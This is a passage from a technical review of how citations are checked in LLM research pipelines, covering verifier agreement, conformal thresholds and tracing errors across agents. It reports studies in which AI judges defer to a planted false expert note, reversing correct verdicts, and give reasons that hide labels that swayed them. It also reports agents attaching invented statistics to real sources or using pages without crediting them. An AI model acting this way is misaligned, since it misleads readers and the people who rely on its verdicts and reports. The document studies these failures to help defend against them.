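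Some apparent self-preference may be plain error, since a model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to rate the same wrong answer highly whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a model of equal ability. Whether the cause is self-preference or plain error matters less for a pipeline than for a theory of bias. If a writing agent misreads "reported fewer falls" as "prevented falls", a verifier running on the same model may well make the same mistake even without self-preference.

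Impressive references may also influence a model's judgment. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines authority bias as preferring answers that include citations, whether or not the answers are correct. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found little of this bias in an early test. Researchers added genuine references to the end of answers, but GPT-4o-mini often marked the answers down for unnecessary citations.

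*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) later found larger effects. It tested every combination of true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, using 220,564 prompts to seven models. Both kinds of citation raised the rate of hallucinated responses compared with no citation. The largest increases, of 3 to 22 percentage points, came from fabricated citations attached to true claims. Since those claims were true, the models can't have erred by accepting a false claim because it had a citation. The prestige of the cited journal or conference made almost no difference.

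Labels giving an answer's author or date can also affect how a model judges it. In tests reported in *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers swapped the labels on two answers and measured how often the judge's choice followed the label. On one of the two test sets, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted the choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's choices by 22. Labelling one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), found that judges almost never mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so reading a verifier's explanation will rarely reveal this kind of bias.

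Tools don't fully protect a judge either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, inspect files, query databases and run code while assessing other agents' work. They then added a false note that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, the note reversed 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the judge had gathered the evidence and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. A language model classified the causes, so the 70% figure also depends on a model's judgment. Notes that asserted an answer had much more effect than requests to check something.

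Most of these experiments asked judges to rate answers or completed tasks, not to compare a claim with a passage, so they don't give error rates for support checks. They do justify some easy precautions. A developer can give the judge only the claim and the passage, without the author's name, the journal or another agent's opinion, since these seldom affect whether a text entails a claim. The developer can also attach different journal names to the same claim and passage and check that the verdict stays the same.

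### Supporting a claim and being its source

A citation can pass a support check even if the model never used the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cite any retrieved page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

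The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere released in 2024 and trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added short phrases it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents and ran the questions again. Adding a bare phrase doesn't make a document support an answer, so a citation to one of these documents suggests that the model was matching words.

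When the team added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated the original statement. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their experiment measured how often the model cited documents they had altered, not what share of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may also have contained real support elsewhere in their text. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model and that adding a phrase might change how the model arrives at its answer.

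A more direct test follows from their definition. A developer can change "a third fewer falls" to "half as many falls" in the text the retriever passes to the writing agent, then run that agent again. If the draft still says "a third" and still cites the trial, the number came from somewhere other than the retrieved text.

When the evidence is divided, it matters whether a model took its claim from the sources or started from a remembered answer and looked for a source to match. A model that looks for a match will find the study that supports its answer and may ignore three that don't, even though every citation can pass a support check. A reader who only wants to confirm the claim may not care how the model arrived at it, because a supporting source is useful either way.

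Citations are less likely to support an answer when they are added after it is written. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers were almost as accurate as when the model read the passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%.

### An audited pipeline at CheckThat! 2026

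Hasan and colleagues built a pipeline that also adds some citations after writing. They entered it in the CheckThat! 2026 competition. Systems received 1,158 claims, each with a verdict and evidence articles (7.8 on average), and wrote a fact-checking article about each claim. In the pipeline, one language model planned, wrote and sometimes revised the text, and an entailment classifier then checked the citations.

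| Measure | Pipeline | Competition baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Citation recall | 0.339 | 0.240 |
| Citation precision | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Entailment | 0.245 | 0.298 |

The pipeline scored highest on coverage and lowest on entailment, the only measure on which it fell below the baseline. Coverage is the share of the supplied web addresses that appear as citations, whether or not the pages support the claims, so a system could raise its score by citing every address it received.

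The score called "entailment" measures how far the generated article and a reference article entail each other, so it doesn't test citations either. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the generated articles cite relevant evidence but don't reproduce the argument that connects it to the verdict. Length may explain part of the gap. The pipeline's target length was 250 to 450 words, while the reference articles averaged 2,105, and half of the score depends on how much of the reference the shorter article entails.

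Citation recall is the score closest to a support check, and it shows that the cited pages entailed only about a third of the cited sentences. This is partly because of the auditor's design. The auditor deletes addresses that weren't in the supplied evidence, adds citations to sentences that have none, and removes redundant citations from sentences that have several. As the paper describes them, none of these steps tests a sentence with a single valid address, so the auditor doesn't correct a sentence that cites the wrong evidence article. The competition's classifier may also have missed real support because it had to read all the cited pages as one combined text.

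### How often conversational agents cite the page that backs a claim

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues collected 171,264 donated conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with records of the agents' searches. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to current models from the same companies, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

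They split each answer that used web search into claims and looked for a page that entailed each one. They first checked the citation right after the claim, then the answer's other citations, and finally pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited.

| Where the judge found support | Share of all claims |
|---|---|
| Citation right after the claim | 30–46% |
| Another page cited in the answer | A substantial share (no range in the text) |
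| A search result the answer didn't cite | 14–53% (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) |
| No page found | 15–20% or more |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the ranges cover different platforms and both parts of the study. The percentages cover all claims, including those with no citation directly after them, so the first row doesn't mean that more than half of the attached citations were wrong. Fan and colleagues and *ReportBench* counted only claims that came with a source, which partly explains why their support rates are higher.

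Invented addresses were a much smaller problem. The team classed only 1–2% of cited addresses as hallucinated, using the categories from the earlier study by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch. An existence check would therefore pass nearly all of these citations, but a reader who opened the cited page would often not find the claim there.

Some claims matched only search results that the agent hadn't cited. Amani and colleagues suspect that agents use such pages without crediting them, but entailment can't establish this, because a claim from parametric memory will also match a page that happens to state the same fact, as in the Berlin example. The "no page found" group may include both claims from memory and claims whose source the team's software failed to download.

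Human annotators agreed with 93% of a sample of the entailment verdicts. But each platform had a judge from its own company, partly to avoid sending users' conversations to a competitor, so differences between platforms may reflect the judges as well as the agents.

Claims without a matching page were also less accurate. ChatGPT's claims had an average factuality score of 3.47 out of 5 when the attached citation backed them, 3.33 when they matched only an uncited search result, and 2.84 when they had no match. A pipeline that can recheck only some claims should start with those that have no match.

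## How far verifiers disagree and how to limit what they miss

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a support rate depends on the verifier by having five verifiers check the same citations. Four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families first answered research questions under the published instructions of two literature-review agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and under a bare setup without retrieval. Each verifier then checked whether each cited passage supported its sentence.

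Across verifiers and setups, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. That range slightly exaggerates the verifier's effect, because the 3% comes from the bare setup and the two agents' rates were a few points higher under every verifier. A sample of 300 citations from the agents gives a cleaner comparison. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution, flagged 13 of them (4%), GPT-4o flagged 20 (7%), and DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier, flagged 53 (18%). These counts, and those below, were calculated from the published percentages.

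### Agreement on passes and on flags

Goo and colleagues measured agreement separately for passes and flags. For two verifiers A and B,

agreement on flags = 2 × citations both flagged ÷ (A's flags + B's flags),

and the formula for passes is the same with "passed" in place of "flagged". The three verifiers scored 0.90 to 0.96 on passes but only 0.27 to 0.30 on flags.

The high agreement scores on passes mostly reflect the fact that nearly all the citations passed. Two verifiers that flagged 13 and 20 of the 300 citations at random would still score about 0.94, only slightly below the 0.96 for AttrScore and GPT-4o.

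The scores are low because the verifiers differ in how strict they are and in which citations they flag. AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of the same citations, which gives a score of 18 ÷ 66, or 0.27. DeBERTa-NLI raised four times as many flags as AttrScore, so the score couldn't have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged everything AttrScore did. Much of their disagreement is therefore a difference in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o raised similar numbers of flags and could have scored up to 0.79, but they agreed on only 5 citations and scored 0.30. These two disagree about which citations are bad, although with so few flags the margin of error on their score runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

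### How strict verifiers treat good citations

To find out which verdicts were right, the team ran all five verifiers on 208 human-labeled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. The passage supported the claim in 137 pairs and didn't in the other 71. In the table, recall is the share of supported pairs that a verifier passes, and specificity, or detection rate, is the share of unsupported pairs that it flags.

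| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Good pairs rejected (of 137) | Bad pairs missed (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 69 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 74 | 6 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 96 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 103 | 2 |

DeBERTa-NLI misses almost no bad pairs but rejects three quarters of the good ones. Goo and colleagues infer that strict verifiers report high unsupported rates partly because they reject good citations.

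That is plausible, but the table can't show how large the part is. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI flagged 75% of good citations and 97% of bad ones. At those rates it would flag at least 75% of any mixture of the two, but it flagged only 18% of the agents' citations, so its error rates there must be very different. GPT-4o and AttrScore also flagged fewer of the agents' citations than their SciFact error rates allow, even if every citation was good. *Noisy but Valid* handles imperfect judges by estimating their error rates from a small human-labelled set, but here that set would have to be drawn from the agents' own citations.

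A verifier's accuracy also depends on how its prompt is worded. On 802 further SciFact pairs, AttrScore passed 87% of supported claims and caught 72% of unsupported ones with a standard prompt. With the team's more lenient prompt, it passed 94% and caught 48%. The team chose the lenient prompt because it considers losing a good citation worse than an extra review.

Despite these differences, the verifiers rank the SciFact pairs about equally well. Given a random supported pair and a random unsupported pair, AttrScore scores the supported one higher 88% of the time, DeBERTa-NLI 90% and GPT-4o 87%. The verifiers differ mainly in where they set the cutoff, which a developer can change. GPT-4o is an older model, so a newer one might separate the pairs better.

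### Why a majority vote doesn't supply a standard

A majority vote among the five verifiers would be strict too. Together they wrongly rejected the 137 good pairs 356 times, so however those errors overlap, a majority must have rejected at least 34 of the pairs (25%). Replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one would change the outcome, and the vote can't show which panel is right.

Verifiers also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 entailment questions, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

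effective judges = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation. For nine judges, the result is 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation can raise it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Kohli identified the best judge from the human labels, though, so a team without labels couldn't have picked it.

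More capable models still tend to err on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Voting can still be a sensible way to combine verdicts. Hossain and colleagues used human-labelled examples to choose a voting rule for eight factuality datasets, and ended up with a simple majority every time. But someone still has to measure how often the majority is right, and that takes human labels.

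### Setting a threshold from known bad citations

Goo and colleagues replace the verifier's own cutoff with one based on human-labelled cases. Their method, split conformal prediction, sets the cutoff so that the error rate on similar new cases stays within a limit. They apply it to AttrScore, which scores from 0 to 1 how likely a passage is to support a claim.

The developer first collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, runs the verifier on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The developer also chooses a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, and calculates

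*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The *k*-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the pipeline flags every citation that scores at or below it.

With 25 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, (25 + 1) × 0.9 is 23.4, so *k* rounds up to 24 and the threshold is the second-highest of the 25 scores. If that score is 0.61, the pipeline flags every citation that scores 0.61 or less.

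Suppose a new unsupported citation is exchangeable with the other 25, meaning that any ordering of the 26 is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. If it is among the 24 lowest, it can't exceed the threshold, so the pipeline catches it. The chance of that is 24 in 26, or 92.3%. In general, the chance is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how the formula sets *k*. Ties can't lower this chance, because the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.

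The guaranteed limit on misses holds even with a poor verifier. One that gave out random scores would also catch 92% of unsupported citations, but it would flag about 92% of the good ones too. A better verifier flags fewer good citations, so a person has fewer of them to review.

The calibration set contains only unsupported citations because, if 95% of an agent's citations are good, a threshold that gives the right result for 95% of all citations could still miss every bad one. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes the general solution, which is to calibrate each class separately.

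### How many labelled citations the rule needs

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few labeled cases. In simulations with 25 calibration cases and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues' rule caught 92.2% of unsupported citations, while a threshold set at the 90th percentile of the 25 scores caught 84.8%. With 200 cases, the two rules' catch rates differed by less than a percentage point.

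The rule stops working when *k* is larger than *n*, because there is no *k*-th score to use. It therefore needs

*n* ≥ 1/α − 1,

a minimum that *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) also gives. A 90% target takes at least 9 unsupported citations, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99. With 9 and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With 8, *k* is still 9, so the pipeline has to flag everything to keep the guarantee.

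Nine cases are enough for the proof but not for much confidence in a particular threshold. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, so one unlucky set can give a lower catch rate. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. With 25 cases and a 90% target, the true catch rate has a 27% chance of being below 90% and about a 3% chance of being below 80%. With 200 cases, it will usually be between 86% and 94%.

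A developer who needs a promise about one particular threshold can use a stricter rule, the umbrella algorithm in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). It limits the chance δ that the true miss rate exceeds α. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the chance of a violation when the threshold is the *k*-th score:

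*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. For 25 cases and α = 0.1, *v*(24) is 27% and *v*(25) is 7%. A developer who accepts a 10% chance of violation must therefore use the highest score instead of the second-highest. The smallest workable *n* also rises, from 9 to 22.

### When the calibration cases are too easy

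The proof depends on the calibration cases resembling the bad citations the pipeline will check. Goo and colleagues calibrated on QASA, a set of questions about research papers in which people had marked the supporting passages. To create unsupported cases, they paired each claim with another passage from the same paper. AttrScore gave these easy mismatches an average score of 0.20.

They then tried the resulting thresholds on the 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact, where the passage is on topic but doesn't support the claim. These pairs averaged 0.50.

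| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The verifier was supposed to catch 90% of unsupported citations, but it caught only 37% of the 71 in the test. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 48%, which is still far below the target. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact pairs close to the hardest case and expect real citation errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty. They didn't label the agents' own citations, so the catch rate in actual use is unknown.

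Recalibrating on harder cases raises the catch rate but makes review take much longer. Catching 90% of the SciFact cases requires a threshold of 0.83, at which AttrScore flags about 46% of the agents' citations. At the old threshold, it flagged about 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2. If a person needs five minutes per flag, the time to review 1,000 citations rises from three to five hours to 38 hours. The new threshold also seems to come from the same 71 cases, so the 90% catch rate isn't an independent test result.

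Goo and colleagues advise developers to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate the threshold on the unsupported ones. Taken literally, this can't work, because every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so a new threshold based on those scores can't be higher. The sample would exclude the highest-scoring bad citations, which the old threshold missed.

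The sample has to come from all the system's citations, including those that passed. This takes far more labelling, because only the unsupported ones count towards *n*. If 5% of citations are unsupported, a reviewer has to label about 180 to find nine of them and about 4,000 to find 200.

### Moving a citation to another passage

Some flagged sentences are well supported by a passage that the agent retrieved but didn't cite. Before sending a flagged sentence to a person, Goo and colleagues' program tries to repair the citation, a step they call re-attribution. It ranks the other retrieved passages and has the verifier check the top one against the claim. If the verifier accepts the passage, the program changes the citation and leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the sentence to a person for review.

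In one case, a sentence stated that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage said only that developers train word embeddings on such data. The program found another passage about how models leak information, and the verifier accepted it. In another case, a sentence claimed that a training method might need further alignment. None of the retrieved passages supported this, so the program marked the citation as unverified.

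The default ranking method is BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. On QASA, it ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random choice. Ranking by AttrScore's own scores put the right passage first 58% of the time, compared with 51–52% for the two Qwen models and 74–76% for the two Gemma models. On the quarter of cases with the least shared vocabulary, BM25 found the right passage 30% of the time and the better Gemma model found it 53% of the time.

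The second check is necessary because word overlap in SciFact was almost the same for supporting and contradicting passages. *CiteFix* (2025) describes a simpler repair that replaces a claim's citations with the same number of best-matching documents. That method still attaches a document when none of those retrieved supports the claim.

A repair can hide an error even with the second check. The program proposes a passage because it resembles the claim, so a wrong proposal is likely to be a hard case, and AttrScore at its native cutoff missed 33 of the 71 hard cases in SciFact. The conformal guarantee covers only the citations the agent wrote, not replacements a program selected for their similarity. It would be safer to log every changed citation and have a person check a sample. Goo and colleagues also found that, for most of the agents' truly unsupported claims, no retrieved passage would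 have served as a replacement.

### Support is not correctness

As a control, the team ran the verifier on 843 questions from PubMedQA, where each question is labeled yes or no according to a medical study's conclusion. The verifier's agreement with those labels was 0.02 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The team expected this, because a passage can support "the treatment doesn't work" just as well as "the treatment works". The result shows that the verifier's score can't be used in place of a study's conclusion, but not that the verifier judges support well, since a verifier that guessed would also produce a result near zero.

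### Other guarantees for factual claims

Goo and colleagues' guarantee covers individual citations. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced one for whole answers. Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each and deletes those with low scores. It sets the threshold using the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each of a set of labelled answers. With a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that this isn't the same as 90% of the claims being true.

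An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested how often this happens when an agent decides what to search for. With a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of answers kept any claims, depending on the model and the questions. The lowest figure was for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where filtering left 83% of the questions without an answer. Of the answers that remained, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% of answers without filtering. The calibration also depends on each model's own labels of whether its claims were supported, a kind of verdict that Goo and colleagues avoid by using human labels. Goo and colleagues' guard keeps the flagged sentence for a person to review, which takes time but doesn't delete true claims.

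*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) offers the opposite guarantee. It calibrates its detector on answers without hallucinations, which limits how many good answers the detector flags. A conference that punishes authors would need that kind of limit.

Goo and colleagues measured how the difficulty of calibration cases affects the guarantee, and they present this measurement as new. It may be new for citation checks, but two earlier studies found much the same for other factual claims. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, also calibrated on hallucinated answers alone, using scores for how closely an answer matched its source. When the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, the method caught 96% of them and flagged no good answers. When they were errors ChatGPT had made, it still caught about 95% but also flagged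 every good answer. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on the same data, flagged 7% of good answers but caught only 67% of the errors.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, replaced some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up but left many more answers empty.

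Weighting the calibration cases can help when only the mix of cases changes. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, keep the calibration cases most similar to each new one and give the closest the most weight. On mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions, this kept the detection rate closer to the target than a fixed threshold did. But the method can only reweight cases it already has. If every calibration case is an easy mismatch, reweighting can't reveal how the verifier scores an on-topic passage that doesn't support the claim.

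## How claims and citations change as they pass between agents

In a pipeline with several agents, the writing agent often works from other agents' notes and may never receive the passages it cites. Each round of summarising leaves something out, and if that is a qualification or a claim's citation, the pipeline can cite badly even when its retriever found good sources.

Developers deliberately compress the text that agents pass to each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) calls search essentially compression. In the system it describes, several agents read in parallel and pass only their most important findings to a lead agent. The software cuts off the lead agent's input above 200,000 tokens.

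### Copying a message and condensing it

Passing a message between agents changes it little if each agent only has to copy it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote briefs with twelve invented facts each, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Six agents restated each brief in turn, seeing only the previous agent's message. At least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format with a strong model, compared with 61% to 82%, depending on the format, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

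Research agents also have to choose what to keep and combine it with other material. Zeng cites a study of such a chain, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents passed on rules they had worked out themselves, and all six models tested lost something in the handoff.

Agents that copy faithfully also copy mistakes. Zeng changed one name midway through the weak model's chains, and the wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of the chains. Nothing else in the message could have revealed the error. Later steps in research agents can also build on content that an earlier step invented, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls "propagation hallucination".

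### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method for finding the agent that introduced an error. They studied three open-source research systems whose agents have similar roles. A searcher summarises web pages or copies snippets from them, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator directs the other agents and writes the final report.

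Their test covers one agent at a time. It assumes that everything the agent received was true and correctly cited, and checks only what the agent did with it. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges each sentence in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage.
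3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is a missing citation.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

In a made-up example, an orchestrator receives three notes. The first reports that walking reduces falls by a third and cites Moreau and Lind. The second reports that walking lowers blood pressure and cites another study. The third reports that most walking programmes last under a year and cites nothing.

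| Sentence in the report | Citation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Walking cuts falls by a third and improves sleep. | Moreau and Lind | Hallucination |
| Walking cuts falls by a third, but most programmes last under a year. | Moreau and Lind | Reliance on uncited input |
| Walking cuts falls by a third. | None | Missing citation |
| Walking cuts falls by a third and lowers blood pressure. | Moreau and Lind | Insufficient citations |

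The test stops at the first error, so a sentence that is both invented and uncited counts only as a hallucination. The last step can be too strict. If a note cites two studies for a claim and an agent keeps only one, the step counts an error even when that study is enough to confirm the claim.

To check the method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from one of the systems, AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the students' final label for 76% of the sentences (Cohen's kappa was 0.62). The students also disagreed among themselves (kappa was 0.71 between two students).

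### Following one sentence back to its origin

The team used the same test to trace errors in finished reports. They first checked each sentence of the report against the pages it cited. If the pages didn't support a sentence, they tested the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passed, they tested the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and kept moving back until an agent failed or they reached the original page.

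Take the invented trial by Moreau and Lind again, which counted falls but didn't record fractures. Each agent below cites the trial.

| Agent | What it writes | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Among people over 70, regular walking cut falls by a third and halved hip fractures. | Hallucination |
| Researcher | Over-70s: regular walking cuts falls by a third, halves hip fractures. | Pass |
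| Orchestrator | Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third and halves their hip fractures. | Pass |

The orchestrator's final sentence doesn't match the trial, so we trace the error back through the pipeline. The sentence matches the researcher's note, and the note matches the searcher's summary. The summary doesn't match the trial, so the searcher introduced the error.

Hirsch and colleagues found a chain like this in AI-Q. Its search tool summarised pages about a US Space Force office that coordinates activity between the Earth and the Moon. The summary included a commitment that none of the pages mentioned, to share tracking data through joint databases. The researcher agent repeated the commitment with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report.

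In another chain, the researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud service, including commands that the cited documentation doesn't contain. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague recommendation and kept the citation. The invention is harder to spot in the shorter version because the made-up commands are gone.

### How often each agent makes mistakes

The three systems were AI-Q from NVIDIA, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, they held the top three places among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. The team ran each system on 20 of the tasks and sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per agent per task. The table gives the share of samples that contained mistakes, with the sample size in brackets.

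| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% (189) | 6.4% (110) | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% (192) | 0.9% (110) | 14.9% (154) |
| Researcher | 70.8% (200) | 46.6% (170) | 50.0% (200) |
| Planner | 22.0% (121) | None | Not tested |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | None | 61.6% (190) | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% (193) | 16.8% (183) | 92.5% (176) |

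Summaries of a single page had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences for MS-Agent and 14.9% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q's summaries, which each cover up to three search results, 62.0% of sentences had mistakes. Combining several documents may well be harder, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because AI-Q's summaries are also written by different software, from the commercial search service Tavily. MS-Agent's rate may be low partly because it passes short pages on unchanged instead of summarising them.

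The share of mistakes that were hallucinations also varied. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes but only 31% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's and none of the orchestrator's. Both systems use a stronger model for the orchestrator than for the researcher. AI-Q, for example, uses GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as the researcher. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b at every stage, and most of the mistakes at each stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues think the models' capability explains the pattern, but they didn't test this by running AI-Q or MS-Agent with the same model in every role.

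### Which mistakes reach the report

An agent's mistakes matter to the reader only if they reach the report. On the same 20 tasks, the team measured the reports' citation recall and traced the errors.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors from the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors from other agents | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | Reporter 47.4% | None |
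| Hallucinations, as a share of all errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the reports. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the final text, and much of what the researcher writes doesn't appear in it.

The tracing method also assigns more blame to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first fault. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. The 84.7% is therefore not the share of errors that a perfect orchestrator would remove. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) criticizes earlier work on tracing errors for assuming a single decisive mistake, even though small ones can accumulate.

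MS-Agent's low citation recall is partly a formatting problem. Its reports sometimes cite an internal note by its code, such as "02e74b", which means nothing to a reader, so the team didn't count those citations. Each note lists its web addresses, so an ordinary program could replace the codes with them, but that wouldn't show whether the pages support the claims.

TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality on the benchmark, so a good quality score is no evidence that the cited sources support the claims.

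### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. The first added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, forbidding it to use information without a citation. The second replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages those notes cited. They tested each change separately on all 50 English tasks in the benchmark.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
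|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| No uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Raw snippets | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points without a noticeable loss of quality. All three versions ran on the same 50 tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error on each recall figure is 3 to 4 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance if the versions had run on separate tasks. A paired comparison would be more precise because the tasks were the same, but the paper doesn't report one.

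The new instruction mostly affected missing citations, which fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the combined share of the other two kinds, reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations, must have risen from 22% to 47%. With fewer missing citations, the remaining errors make up a larger share of the total, but that alone would raise the figure only to about 37%. The orchestrator may have begun citing sources for more sentences, but not always enough sources for each.

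The researcher's share of the errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%. This may partly reflect errors that the orchestrator's faults had hidden from the tracing method.

### Where to put the verifier

The simplest support check compares each sentence of the finished report with the notes the writing agent used, but it misses any mistake already in those notes.

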